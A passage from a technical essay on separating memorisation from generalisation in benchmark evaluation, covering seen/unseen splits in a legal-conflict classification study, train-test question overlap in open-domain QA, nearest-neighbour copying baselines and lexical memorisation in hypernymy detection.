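TP is the number of members of the class that the model found, FP the number of items it wrongly put in the class, and FN the number of members it missed. If a class has no members, TP is always zero, so a single item wrongly labelled "no conflict" makes that class's F1 zero. Without such an error, the fraction is 0/0, which the program also counts as zero by default. A perfect classifier would therefore score 100 per cent on the four conflict classes and 0 on the fifth, giving it a macro-F1 of 80 per cent on the seen stratum.

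Liu and Tan sensibly fixed this convention in advance so that the average would have the same denominator even if a random resample contained none of the 48 test items in Definition, the rarest class. Counting an undefined F1 as 100 per cent would have been worse for the seen stratum, because a single wrong "no conflict" answer would then lower a model's average by 20 percentage points.

The ceiling also changes how to read the strata's absolute scores. Both methods score higher on the unseen stratum, which Liu and Tan connect with its many items without a conflict and with a concentration of rare conflict classes on the seen side. Their counts don't support the second explanation for Definition, which has 25 unseen items and 23 seen ones, making up 10 per cent of the unseen stratum and 5 per cent of the seen one. The empty class alone is enough to make the seen score lower. A model could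 have an F1 of 90 on each conflict class among seen items, 80 on each among unseen items, and 98 on "no conflict". Its macro-F1 would be 72 on the seen stratum and 83.6 on the unseen one, although it handles seen conflicts better.

### The same comparison without the empty class

Liu and Tan don't recompute the gains on the four conflict classes, but their tables contain the numbers needed to do so. They give the F1 gain for each class in the unseen stratum of the revision cut. The third column here shows how many of each class's items in that stratum also have an unseen law.

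| Class | Unseen items | Of these, law also unseen | Gain, RoBERTa | Gain, SAILER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 37 | 26 | +1.12 | +0.79 |
| Condition | 43 | 25 | +3.15 | +3.16 |
| Sanction | 17 | 12 | +2.74 | +2.62 |
| Definition | 25 | 20 | +8.69 | +5.18 |
| No conflict | 122 | 65 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The plain average of the five gains is +3.14 for RoBERTa and +2.35 for SAILER, as published. Leaving out "no conflict" gives

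(1.12 + 3.15 + 2.74 + 8.69) / 4 = +3.9 pp

for RoBERTa and +2.9 pp for SAILER.

On the seen stratum, the empty class scores zero for both methods, so the published gain is the sum of the other four classes' gains divided by five. Multiplying it by 5/4 gives the four-class average, which is −0.4 pp for RoBERTa and +1.0 pp for SAILER.

| Encoder | Unseen, four conflict classes | Seen, four conflict classes | Gain contrast |
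|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | +3.9 | −0.4 | −4.3 |
| SAILER | +2.9 | +1.0 | −1.9 |

The difference between the strata stays in the same direction and widens slightly, so the empty class did not create it. Including that class had made both gains look smaller than they are on actual conflicts.

Liu and Tan give no interval for the difference between the two gains, but the published intervals limit how wide it could be. Both gains come from the same eighteen pairs of trained models, so they may vary together or in opposite directions. At worst, the margin on the difference is the sum of the margins on the two gains. For the published five-class figures, using the wider of the two kinds of interval, RoBERTa's difference is −3.4 pp with a margin of at most 1.9 pp, so retraining would be unlikely to reverse it. SAILER's is −1.5 pp with a margin of up to 2.2 pp, so it remains uncertain whether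 its gain is larger on unseen items, although the gain on those items is clearly positive.

Even in the four-class comparison, scores aren't directly comparable between strata. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that the F1 of one class depends on how common the other classes are, because their members can be misclassified into it. Suppose a model finds 8 of 10 definition conflicts and wrongly adds 2 other conflicts to that class. Its F1 for the class is 16/20, or 80 per cent. If the test set also includes pairs without a conflict, and the model mistakes 4 of them for definition conflicts, its F1 falls to 16/24, or 67 per cent, though it labels every conflict as before. Only the unseen stratum contains pairs without a conflict, so only there can a method improve its score by making fewer of these mistakes.

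That doesn't seem to be where the gain comes from. Flagging fewer nonexistent conflicts or missing fewer real ones would have raised the F1 of the "no conflict" class, but that score hardly changed on either encoder. Unless changes in the two kinds of error offset each other, TypedCSIP improved on unseen pairs at identifying the type of conflict, but not at detecting whether there was one. Liu and Tan use the same near-zero change to argue that the large share of pairs without a conflict did not inflate the gain on unseen pairs.

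That benefit to a reviewer is narrower than the headline score suggests. A reviewer has to find the conflict first, and a person who knows that a rule is faulty can often see what kind of fault it is. Another of Liu and Tan's checks also suggests that the skill is specialised. They used the encoder from one run of the simpler version to search for the superior law for a given provision. It ranked the right law first 20.8 percentage points less often than the encoder did before any of this training.

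### Twenty-five definitions

Definition items make up a tenth of the unseen items but account for over half of the RoBERTa gain. Their gain of 8.69 percentage points, divided by five, contributes 1.7 points to the total of 3.1. On SAILER, they account for 44 per cent of the gain.

The largest single part of the result, the RoBERTa gain on definition conflicts, corresponds to roughly four more correct answers per trained model. A model that labels 20 of the 25 definition conflicts correctly and wrongly adds 5 other items to the class has an F1 of 40/50, or 80 per cent. Four more correct answers raise it to 48/54, or 89 per cent, an increase about the size of the RoBERTa gain. The gain is averaged over eighteen seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training, but a different set of 25 definition conflicts might not produce the same gain.

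The unseen gain is less fragile outside Definition, averaging +2.3 pp on RoBERTa and +2.2 pp on SAILER over the other three conflict classes. Condition alone gains about 3.2 pp on both encoders, with intervals above zero. The encoders also agree much better without Definition, which suggests that much of the difference between their unseen gains comes from its 25 items.

The 148 unseen items of the law cut all belong to the 244 unseen items of the revision cut, because a law absent from training can't appear in any training pair. Those 148 include 20 of the 25 definitions. If something peculiar to those 20 favors TypedCSIP, it will raise both unseen gains. The agreement between +3.14 and +3.28 on RoBERTa is therefore much weaker support than two separate sets of test items would provide.

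The law cut's seen stratum consists of the 452 items from the revision cut plus 96 whose law occurs in training with a different correction. Of these 96, 57 have no conflict, so all five classes have members and the 80 per cent ceiling disappears. The RoBERTa gain on this stratum is still only +0.06 pp, which is perhaps the best evidence in the paper that the empty class doesn't explain the pattern. However, pairs without a conflict make up 10 per cent of the seen items and 44 per cent of the unseen ones, so the class mixtures remain very different.

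Those 96 items would be interesting to score separately, because a model can draw on familiarity with the law but has no stored correction for them. This is the partial overlap that the revision cut leaves in. Liu and Tan don't score these items separately, and a score for them can't be recovered by subtraction, because macro-F1 on a stratum isn't the sum of the scores on its parts. It could be computed from the published prediction files, but it would be very noisy, since the group has only five definition conflicts and five sanction conflicts.

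### Other items, near-copies and a well-prepared baseline

The intervals for the strata all come from resampling seeds, so they omit the uncertainty from the choice of test items. When Liu and Tan resampled the items of the full test, the RoBERTa interval (−0.41 to +2.25 pp) included zero, and the SAILER interval (+0.05 to +2.61 pp) only just excluded it. They don't report item-resampled intervals for the strata.

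As a rough extrapolation, cutting the test set from 696 items to 244 would widen RoBERTa's margin of error from about 1.3 to 2.3 pp, because sampling error scales with the inverse square root of the number of items. The number of conflicts falls more sharply, from 574 to 122, and scaling by that instead would give a margin of 2.9 pp. RoBERTa's unseen gain of +3.1 pp would exceed both margins, though the second only barely. SAILER's gain of +2.35 pp would have a margin between 2.2 and 2.8 pp, so its interval might include zero. On these estimates, the unseen gain is probably real for provisions like these, but it could be anywhere from negligible to about 6 pp.

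*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples seeds and items together. This method could produce the missing intervals if it resampled whole keys instead of single items.

Near-copies of a training correction still count as unseen in the revision cut. The law cut has a similar weakness, because a record can refer to several higher laws, and Liu and Tan fingerprint them as one joined text. Suppose a test provision falls under two laws, and the training data contain only the first. The joined text is new, so the item counts as having an unseen law, even though one of the two laws was in the training data. As a next step, Liu and Tan mention a finer cut that would also remove records that share the beginning of this joined text. SAILER's pretraining on legal text may also have included some of the "unseen" laws. The baseline starts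 from the same encoder, so this would matter only if TypedCSIP benefited more from that exposure.

The baseline is a more serious problem for the claim about shortcuts. It trains on the same labelled pairs, so it can also learn that rules under a certain law usually have a faulty sanction, or recognise the 10,000-yuan rule as a near-copy of the 20,000-yuan one. If it already gets most seen items right this way, the negative contrast may only mean that TypedCSIP had little left to gain on those items, as with the invented baseline that already memorises.

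The cuts therefore support a claim about the gain but don't explain the scores themselves. Stored corrections can't directly explain an improvement on items whose corrections were absent from training. TypedCSIP may still use stored corrections on the other 452 items, since the small gain there doesn't rule it out. Comparing the baseline's F1 on the four conflict classes in each stratum would show how much room the baseline had to improve, provided the seen conflicts aren't simply easier.

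If recurring mistakes are typical of legal review, as the three-wheeler rules suggest, much of a reviewer's work resembles the seen items. On these items, the new method improves results by about 1 percentage point with SAILER and by no detectable amount with RoBERTa.

### Was it just more reading?

The gain could also come from extra training rather than recall of stored items, since TypedCSIP gives the encoder three more passes through the benchmark's training texts. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining an English RoBERTa model on the unlabelled texts of each task, hiding some of the words and training the model to fill them in. Scores rose on all eight classification tasks, by between 0.5 and 4.4 points. Liu and Tan's gain falls within that range.

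Liu and Tan tested this with a control on RoBERTa. They replaced the first stage of the simpler version of TypedCSIP with three passes of plain word-filling on the same pairs of law and faulty rule, without conflict types or corrections, and left the second stage unchanged. Over the same eighteen seeds, the control beat the baseline by only 0.15 pp, while the simpler version beat the control by 0.99 pp (interval +0.61 to +1.38).

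Liu and Tan describe the baseline inconsistently. In one place, they say it encodes the law and the rule separately and joins the results. In another, they say it reads both in a single sequence, as TypedCSIP does. If the baseline encoded them separately, TypedCSIP might have gained simply because its encoder can compare the two texts word by word. The control is also evidence against that explanation, because it has the same second stage as the simpler version of TypedCSIP, including the single sequence, and it gained almost nothing.

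The control used little plain pretraining, however. Gururangan and colleagues made 100 passes through each task's texts, with different words hidden each time, while Liu and Tan made three. Three passes make the comparison fair because they match the length of TypedCSIP's first stage. But a longer run of plain pretraining might have closed part of the gap, so the control shows only that typed training achieves more in the same number of passes.

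The control also doesn't test for recall of the corrections, because its training data contains none. TypedCSIP differs from the control both in having the expert's corrected text and in how it trains on that text, and either difference could explain the 0.99 pp gain. Liu and Tan acknowledge that they didn't run the obvious comparison, in which the baseline receives every corrected pair as an additional "no conflict" example. That baseline would have the same corrections in its training data as TypedCSIP, so any benefit from simply memorizing them would tend to cancel out when the two are compared.

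Liu and Tan also cut the replay version's predictions by key but compared the control with the simpler version of the method. They have released the predictions of both versions and the control, so anyone with the benchmark can apply the revision cut to the control. If three passes of plain reading helped on the 244 unseen items and hurt on the 452 seen ones, the control's average of +0.15 pp would hide much of the pattern that Liu and Tan found for TypedCSIP.

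## Question answering: repeated questions, repeated answers and new ones

In the legal benchmark, the repeated corrections match character for character, so hashing finds them. Questions are harder to match because people can word the same question in several ways, each with a different hash. A model that has stored the answer to one wording of "Who played Pink in the film of *The Wall*?" can probably answer the others. Years before Liu and Tan, question-answering researchers faced this problem and split test sets in a way that later studies of overlap have often reused.

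In open-domain question answering, a system receives a factual question with no accompanying text and has to give a short answer. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examines three popular benchmarks for this task. Natural Questions consists of Google searches, TriviaQA of questions from trivia websites, and WebQuestions of suggestions from a search engine. All three had random splits, and none contained an exact duplicate question. An evaluator who hashed the questions would therefore have put every test item in the unseen stratum.

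### A third of the test questions were paraphrases

To count repeated answers, Lewis and colleagues normalised capitals, punctuation, articles and spaces, then checked whether each test answer was also the answer to a training question. They had people identify repeated questions, because they expected automatic paraphrase detection to miss too many paraphrases and wrongly flag too many other questions.

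They drew 1,000 test questions at random from each dataset. For each one, a program listed up to 50 training questions whose answer was the same as the test answer, contained it, or was part of it. Three expert annotators then searched the list for a paraphrase of the test question with the same answer. Filtering by answer was necessary because annotators could not read 79,000 training questions for every test question. The resulting counts are lower bounds, because the annotators would miss any paraphrase outside the list.

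| Dataset | Training questions | Test questions | Answer occurs in training | Question occurs in training as a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79,168 | 3,610 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 78,785 | 11,313 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 3,778 | 2,032 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

The judgements were fairly reliable. Two people annotated the same 100 questions and agreed on 93 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.85.

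In a sample of 100 paraphrases, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two, 14 required some ability to recognise a rewording, and 5 were subtler. For example, one test question asked for the North Sea island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived, and its training counterpart asked for an island that shares its name with a folk-rock band. A repeated question in Natural Questions had 2.8 counterparts in training on average, so a model had several chances to store the answer.

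Lewis and colleagues used these labels to form three groups: repeated questions, new questions whose answer occurs in training, and new questions whose answer does not. The second group overlaps only partly with the training data. A model could do well on it by choosing among answers from training, without being able to produce a new one.

### FiD's lead comes from new questions

Lewis and colleagues compared several systems, three of which search Wikipedia for relevant passages before answering. The two that score highest on Natural Questions are RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) and FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder), which combines 100 passages when it writes its answer. BART and the much larger T5-11B are closed-book systems, which answer from their parameters alone. Lewis and colleagues also built a lookup system that finds the most similar training question and returns that question's answer.

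The scores below are the percentage of a system's answers to Natural Questions that match a reference answer after normalisation. Papers call this measure "Exact Match", but it does not measure matches between test and training data.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
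| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Lewis and colleagues discuss the scores rather than the gains, but subtraction gives the gains over RAG in percentage points:

| Comparison | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD minus RAG | +6.9 | +0.6 | +13.4 | +9.7 |
| T5-11B minus RAG | −7.9 | +6.5 | −12.7 | −15.4 |

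FiD is hardly better than RAG on repeated questions but much better on new ones. Its gain over RAG is 9.1 percentage points smaller on repeated questions than on questions with no training overlap. FiD's advantage therefore doesn't come from better recall of the benchmark's training questions.

T5-11B beats FiD and RAG on repeated questions but gets only 9.4 per cent right when nothing overlaps, a drop 21.9 percentage points larger than RAG's. On a test set of repeated questions alone, it would look like the best of the five systems. It also trained on the development questions, which gave it about 10 per cent more data than the others and which the overlap search didn't cover. Some of its "new" questions may therefore have had a counterpart in its training data, in which case 9.4 per cent overstates its accuracy on new questions.

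A lack of room for improvement on repeated questions probably doesn't explain FiD's negative contrast, because T5-11B outscored RAG by 6.5 points on those questions, while FiD outscored it by only 0.6.

However, the groups are small, with about 325 repeated questions and 364 with no overlap among the 1,000 annotated. If FiD and RAG disagreed on a fifth of the questions in each group, the contrast would have a standard error of 3.4 pp and an interval of roughly −16 to −2 pp. The contrast is therefore fairly certain to be negative, but its size is uncertain. The gains in the three groups, weighted by their shares of the sample, also average 7.9 pp, compared with the published 6.9 pp for all 3,610 test questions.

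The drop in each system's own score is harder to interpret than the gain. In the version Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel published in 2021, scores are on average 61 points lower on non-repeated data than on repeated data, across systems and datasets. Some of that gap probably comes from the answers. Countries, whole numbers and public figures are frequent answers, so they tend to appear in training and be left out of the no-overlap group. The answers that remain in that group are rarer and may be harder for any system. Lewis and colleagues mention this difference in frequency, but they have no control for measuring its effect, such as the PayPal study's public model, which never trained on the benchmark.

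Answer frequency could also affect the gain. Reading 100 passages may help most with obscure answers, so FiD's advantage would appear on the new questions even if neither system had memorized any training data.

### What copying alone can achieve

The lookup system is useful because we know exactly what it can do. It can't produce an answer that is absent from training, so it necessarily scores zero on questions with no overlap. On the other questions, its score measures how well a system could do by recognising a similar training question and copying its answer.

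BART, a trained neural network, scores 26.5 on Natural Questions, 0.2 points below lookup. It also scores below lookup on TriviaQA (26.7 to 28.9) but slightly above it on WebQuestions (27.4 to 26.4). Given the lookup score, BART's result on Natural Questions mostly reflects how many questions the dataset repeats, rather than BART's ability to answer the questions people ask Google.

The comparison differs for FiD, which beats lookup by only 1.9 points on repeated questions, but by 41.3 points where only the answer is repeated and 34.5 where neither the question nor the answer is. Repeated questions therefore barely distinguish a system that reads Wikipedia from one that copies training answers.

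T5-11B outperforms BART by about the same amount on all three subsets, with gains of 9.6 points on repeated questions, 12.0 where only the answer recurs and 8.6 where neither recurs. The larger model stores more training questions and also more facts that those questions didn't supply. A comparison of gains across subsets always describes a pair of systems, because the same model can appear to rely on shortcuts or to be a real improvement depending on the baseline.

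Lookup gets only 69.4 per cent right even on repeated questions. It may pick the wrong training question, and the expected answers in these datasets are not always consistent. For example, two nearly identical questions about where Dolly Parton grew up have different expected answers, "Tennessee" and "Sevierville".

The result also depends on how lookup measures similarity between questions. The version in the table uses the representations of a trained retrieval model. A simpler version, which counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, scores 56.8 on repeated questions and 22.2 overall.

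Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, extended the idea to eleven datasets. They represented each text as a list of numbers, found the training item closest to each test item and copied its label. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the datasets, with a general-purpose text representation. The last column, calculated from their scores, gives copying's gain over guessing as a share of the trained model's gain over guessing.

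| Dataset | Guessing | Copying the nearest label | Trained model | Share achieved by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 25.7 | 89.8 | 95.5 | 92% |
| SST-2 (tone of a film review) | 48.9 | 78.9 | 96.8 | 63% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 33.2 | 45.9 | 89.9 | 23% |
| WinoGrande (which person a sentence means) | 49.6 | 51.8 | 78.4 | 8% |

These figures can't all mean the same thing as in question answering, because AG News has only four topics. For a story about the insurer Allianz and a court ruling, the nearest training item is another story about Allianz and the same ruling, which does look like a repeat. But two unrelated football reports would also share the label "sports", and classifying the second by its resemblance to the first is a reasonable way to do the task. Copying is stronger evidence of recall when there are thousands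 of possible answers and a similar question usually has a different one.

Kambhatla and colleagues also tried copying labels from similar training items, using representations from a model already trained on the task to measure similarity. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 45.9 to 89.1 per cent, almost the trained model's own score. The training data were the same, so the rise can't come from more overlap. It came from fine-tuning, which had moved items with the same label close together. A copying baseline should therefore measure similarity with a model that hasn't been trained on the task.

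### Degrees of similarity instead of yes or no

Hand annotation is expensive, and it is not always clear whether a paraphrase counts as a repeat. In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) scored each test item by its similarity to the closest training item and split the test set at several levels of similarity. They measured similarity by comparing the words in the two texts, ignoring word order and very common words.

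On a dataset for finding gene names in scientific sentences, Elangovan and colleagues divided the scale of similarity to the training data into four equal bands. F1 rose from 74.5 in the least similar band to 82.4 and then 87.1, but fell to 78.5 in the most similar. That top band held only 47 of the 5,000 test sentences, and six of them, all of which had exact copies of their text in the training data, caused much of the drop. When Elangovan and colleagues formed four groups of equal size instead, F1 rose steadily with similarity, from 75.4 to 79.8, 82.1 and 85.9.

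Those six sentences also show that seen items are not always easy, since the model had trained on the same text and still missed gene names in it.

Counting shared words can miss differences in meaning. Elangovan and colleagues give the example of the film reviews "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie", which score 100 per cent for similarity because the method discards "not" as a common word. The label stored for the first review would be wrong for the second.

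### Taking questions apart

Paraphrase annotation identifies repeated questions but leaves all others in one mixed group, as an exact-pair split does for laws and rules. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) separates questions that combine familiar parts in new ways from questions that contain a new part.

They broke each question into what they call atoms: the question word, the verb, any named entities with a Wikipedia page, and other important phrases. "Who is the main character in Green Eggs and Ham?" becomes *who*, *is*, *main character* and *Green Eggs and Ham*. With *S*(*q*) for the set of atoms in a test question *q*, the three categories are:

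- **Overlap:** *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*q*′) for some training question *q*′. One training question contains all the atoms.
- **New composition:** *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*q*₁′) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*q*ₖ′), but *S*(*q*) is not a subset of any single *S*(*q*ᵢ′). Training contains all the atoms, spread over several questions.
- **New entity:** *S*(*q*) contains a named entity that occurs in no training question.

The question "What is the most popular religion in Sweden" is a new composition because the training data includes the same question about Ukraine and mentions Sweden elsewhere. Among the four levels of novelty for pairs, a new composition is like a pair whose parts both occurred in training but never together, and a new entity is like a pair with one new part.

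A set of atoms does not record who did what to whom. "When did France invade Spain" and "when did Spain invade France" have the same atoms but different answers. Liu and colleagues therefore used the definitions only to find candidates, which four expert annotators then checked. Overlap candidates also needed a similar answer, and the annotators accepted only superficial paraphrases. In Natural Questions, this left 837 overlap questions, 1,105 new compositions and 597 questions with a new entity. Together these make up about 70 per cent of the test set, and the remaining questions belong to none of the three groups.

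| System | All questions | Overlap | New composition | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 53.1 | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 26.5 | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The gains are close to those from the earlier split, although this FiD has a slightly higher total score. FiD leads RAG by 3.1 points on overlap questions, 9.6 on new compositions and 10.1 on new entities. T5-11B again beats RAG on overlap questions, by 5.7 points, but trails it by 12.9 on new compositions and 25.1 on new entities. These results are useful support for the earlier ones because Liu and colleagues annotated more than twice as many repeated questions, but both studies drew their questions from the same test set.

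### Familiar names were harder than new ones

The closed-book systems do worst on questions with new entities, as expected, since fine-tuning taught them nothing about those names. T5-11B often repeats answers from the training data, which contains 53 per cent of its answers to questions with a new entity and 63 per cent of its answers to new compositions.

FiD and RAG show the reverse order, doing worse on new combinations of familiar atoms than on new entities. The pattern is clear on Natural Questions but not on every dataset. On TriviaQA, FiD scores 58.1 on new compositions and 66.2 on new entities, while RAG scores almost the same on both. On WebQuestions, RAG is slightly worse on new entities. That dataset has fewer than 4,000 training questions, so even well-known names can count as new.

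Retrieval is worse for both kinds of new question than for overlap questions, but by about the same amount, so it does not explain the difference between the two kinds. The first 20 passages include the right answer for 74.7 per cent of new compositions and 75.4 per cent of questions with a new entity, compared with 89.5 per cent of overlap questions.

The problem seems to be what the retrieved passages contain. For "Who played Mary in Christmas with the Kranks?", no retrieved passage mentions both Mary and the film. According to one passage, Felicity Huffman, the right answer, appeared in the film, and according to another, so did Julie Gonzalo, FiD's answer. For a question about the detective in *Little Boy Blue*, a new entity, one passage includes the series, the role and the actor together. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single passage more often contains all the needed information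 when the question involves a new entity.

Familiar entities also have more distractors. Among new compositions, accuracy falls as the entity becomes more common in the training questions. Asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD answers 2.2 million instead of the correct 3.2 million. The wrong figure is the number of farms, which appears in another passage from the same article. Questions about a country can also be ambiguous. For example, the salary of a member of Congress depends on the year, which the question doesn't specify.

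A new composition can contain only entities that occur in training, so it tends to involve common ones like the USA, whereas new entities are likely to be rarer. The lower score on new compositions may therefore be due as much to common names and vague questions as to difficulty combining familiar parts. Liu and colleagues estimate that FiD's accuracy would rise by about 4 points if it did as well on common entities as on rare ones, so entity frequency matters but does not clearly explain the whole gap.

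To test whether new entities were a problem in themselves, they took 100 questions with a single new entity and replaced it, in the question and in the passages, with an entity from the training data. If the unfamiliar names were holding FiD back, its answers should have changed, but 73 stayed the same. Of the 27 that changed, only three went from wrong to right, and some changed because of faults in the replacement or a different level of detail, such as "624 CE" instead of "13 March 624 CE".

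FiD evidently reads passages about unknown names roughly as well as passages about known ones. The experiment tests only the reading step, because the search had already used the original name and Liu and colleagues included only questions whose passages contained the answer. They also did not test the opposite change, turning a new composition into a familiar one without changing its difficulty. Their view that composition is the real obstacle is a plausible explanation for the remaining difficulty.

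### Does a repeated question mean a recalled answer?

If a closed-book system scores high on repeated questions and very low on others, stored answers are almost the only explanation. FiD, however, can also read the answer in Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues varied the passages FiD was given and reported the results by group, in per cent.

| Passages given to FiD | Overlap | New composition | New entity |
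|---|---|---|---|
| Those it retrieved | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| One with the answer, the rest random | 74.3 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| All random | 5.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

With only random passages, FiD answers 5 per cent of the repeated questions. If its parameters held usable answers, it should have managed far more, as BART does with no passages. This doesn't prove that the answers are absent, because FiD may have learned to answer only from the passages it is given. But it does show that a system can score high on the seen stratum while barely using stored answers.

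The retriever could be doing the memorising instead. FiD's retriever was trained on questions from the benchmark, so it may recognise a repeated question and fetch the passage it learned to associate with it. *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (2021) reports separate results on test questions without answer overlap because a retriever trained on the questions can memorise them, while an unsupervised one cannot.

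In the middle row of the table, where every question comes with one passage that contains the answer, the gap between overlap questions and new compositions shrinks from 38.9 to 28.2 points. This suggests that better retrieval accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap. The rest could come from a reader model trained on the same questions, from clearer passages or from easier questions, and the split can't separate these causes.

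### More training data puts the split out of date

Whether an item counts as seen depends on the training set. Lewis and colleagues labelled the test questions by comparing them with the benchmark's own training questions, so the labels stop being accurate when a system trains on anything else.

*PAQ* (Lewis, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced 65 million question-answer pairs that a program generated from Wikipedia to cover questions people are likely to ask. The researchers trained BART on these pairs and also built RePAQ, a lookup system that searches them for the most similar question. They then reused the three groups from Natural Questions.

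| System | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, benchmark questions only | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| BART, with generated questions added | 28.2 | 52.8 | 24.4 | 9.4 |
| The same, then the benchmark questions again | 32.7 | 69.8 | 22.2 | 7.5 |
| RePAQ | 47.3 | 73.5 | 39.7 | 26.0 |

Between the second and third rows, one more round of training on the benchmark's training questions raises the total score by 4.5 points. Only the split shows that this gain comes entirely from repeated questions, where the score rises by 17.0 points, while scores on the other two groups fall by 2.2 and 1.9 points. *PAQ* attributes this to the model remembering the benchmark's questions better and the generated ones worse.

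RePAQ scores 26.0 per cent on entirely new questions, above RAG's 24.8, even though RePAQ is a lookup system and the benchmark lookup scored zero on the same group. The questions are new relative to the benchmark's training set, but many have a close counterpart among the 65 million generated questions. When RePAQ is right, the question it found is a paraphrase of the test question in 89 per cent of cases, and 9 per cent of all test questions appear word for word among the generated ones. The program produced these matches from Wikipedia, not from a leaked test set. Even so, "both new" does not accurately describe this group for RePAQ, and an evaluator would have to split the test set again, using the generated questions as the training data.

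*Domain-matched Pre-training Tasks for Dense Retrieval* (2021) reports a new split of this kind for retrieval models pretrained on the 65 million generated pairs before the usual fine-tuning. With four of the five encoders in the study, the share of Natural Questions items with a correct passage among the first 20 rose by 3.4 to 5.4 points. The models may have improved by remembering passages for the 9 per cent of test questions that appear verbatim in the generated set.

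On those questions, the model with the extra pretraining scored 95.5 per cent and the otherwise identical baseline scored 94.8. The baseline had not trained on the generated set, so its high score means these questions were easy. They make up 9 per cent of the test set, so the 0.7-point gain adds about 0.06 points to the total. Even a perfect score on them would have added less than half a point, so verbatim matches can't explain an improvement of several points.

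The pretrained model might still have memorised paraphrases of the test questions. To check, the researchers counted how many words separated each test question from its nearest generated one. The average was 2.5 words for questions both models answered correctly and about 3.2 for those only the pretrained model answered correctly, with a similar distance for those only the baseline answered correctly. The new successes are therefore not unusually close to the pretraining questions, which counts against memorisation. But changing three words can leave the meaning of a short question intact, and the study had no human annotation of paraphrases like the one Lewis and colleagues made.

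T5-11B and BART were also pretrained on large text collections, and neither Lewis and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured overlap with that text. *NanoKnow* (2026) divides Natural Questions by whether the answer occurs in a model's known pretraining corpus, and finds higher accuracy at every model size on the questions whose answers occur there. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, point out that standard filters miss training items that paraphrase a test item. They searched the whole post-training dataset of the language model Olmo 3 for such paraphrases, matching by meaning instead of wording.

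## Re-splitting the data and training again

An evaluator who divides a fixed test set by training overlap is limited by how the data was originally split. If almost every test pair has a part that appeared in training, very few pairs remain for testing the model on unfamiliar parts. The evaluator can instead split the data again, so that chosen words, drugs or proteins occur in only the training set or only the test set, and retrain the model on the new training set.

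Re-splitting lets the evaluator control the training data, but it gives up the main advantage of dividing an existing test set by overlap, where the same trained model answers both the overlapping and non-overlapping items. After a re-split, the model is trained on different data, usually less of it, and tested on different items. Any of these changes can lower the score.

### Is a cat an animal?

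Hypernymy detection is the task of deciding whether the first word in a pair names a kind of the second. The right answer is yes for (cat, animal) and no for (cat, whiskers). If the training data contain (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all labelled yes, a model may learn only that "animal" in second place usually means yes. It will then accept (horse, animal), but also (rifle, animal). Levy and colleagues named this effect lexical memorization in 2015.

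A model can learn that a particular word usually appears in true pairs, just as it can learn that a particular law usually appears in conflicts. Splitting the test set by exact pairs can't detect this shortcut, and word-pair data give a model many chances to learn it. In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) trained classifiers on a dataset called BLESS. The 1,185 true pairs in its training portion share only 129 second words, or about nine pairs per word.

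Their classifier could not have compared the two words even in principle. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the texts in which the word occurs, then puts the two vectors end to end and gives each number a weight. The score of a pair is therefore a sum:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = *a*(*x*) + *b*(*y*) + *c*

Here *a* depends only on the first word, *b* only on the second, and *c* is a constant. It follows that

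*s*(rifle, animal) + *s*(salmon, weapon) = *s*(rifle, weapon) + *s*(salmon, animal)

The classifier accepts a pair when the pair's score is positive. If it accepts both true pairs on the right, the total is positive, so it must also accept at least one of the false pairs on the left.

An experiment in *Hypernyms under Siege* supports this. The researchers added 139 mismatched pairs of this sort to the test data, and the classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision over the 100 pairs it ranked highest fell from 99.5 to 57.5 per cent. On the same data, the average precision of a measure that compares the two words' contexts without training on labelled pairs rose from 81.8 to 88.2 per cent.

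### Keeping the words apart

Levy and colleagues proposed a lexical split, in which training and test data have no words in common. To make one, an evaluator can assign each word to training, validation or test and keep only the pairs whose two words landed in the same set. The price is the pairs that straddle two sets. If the shares of words in the three sets are *p*, *q* and *r*, and the assignment is random, the expected share of pairs that survive is

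*p*² + *q*² + *r*²

Splitting the vocabulary in half discards half of the pairs and leaves each side with a quarter of the original data. *Hypernyms under Siege* reports about these proportions for Levy and colleagues' split.

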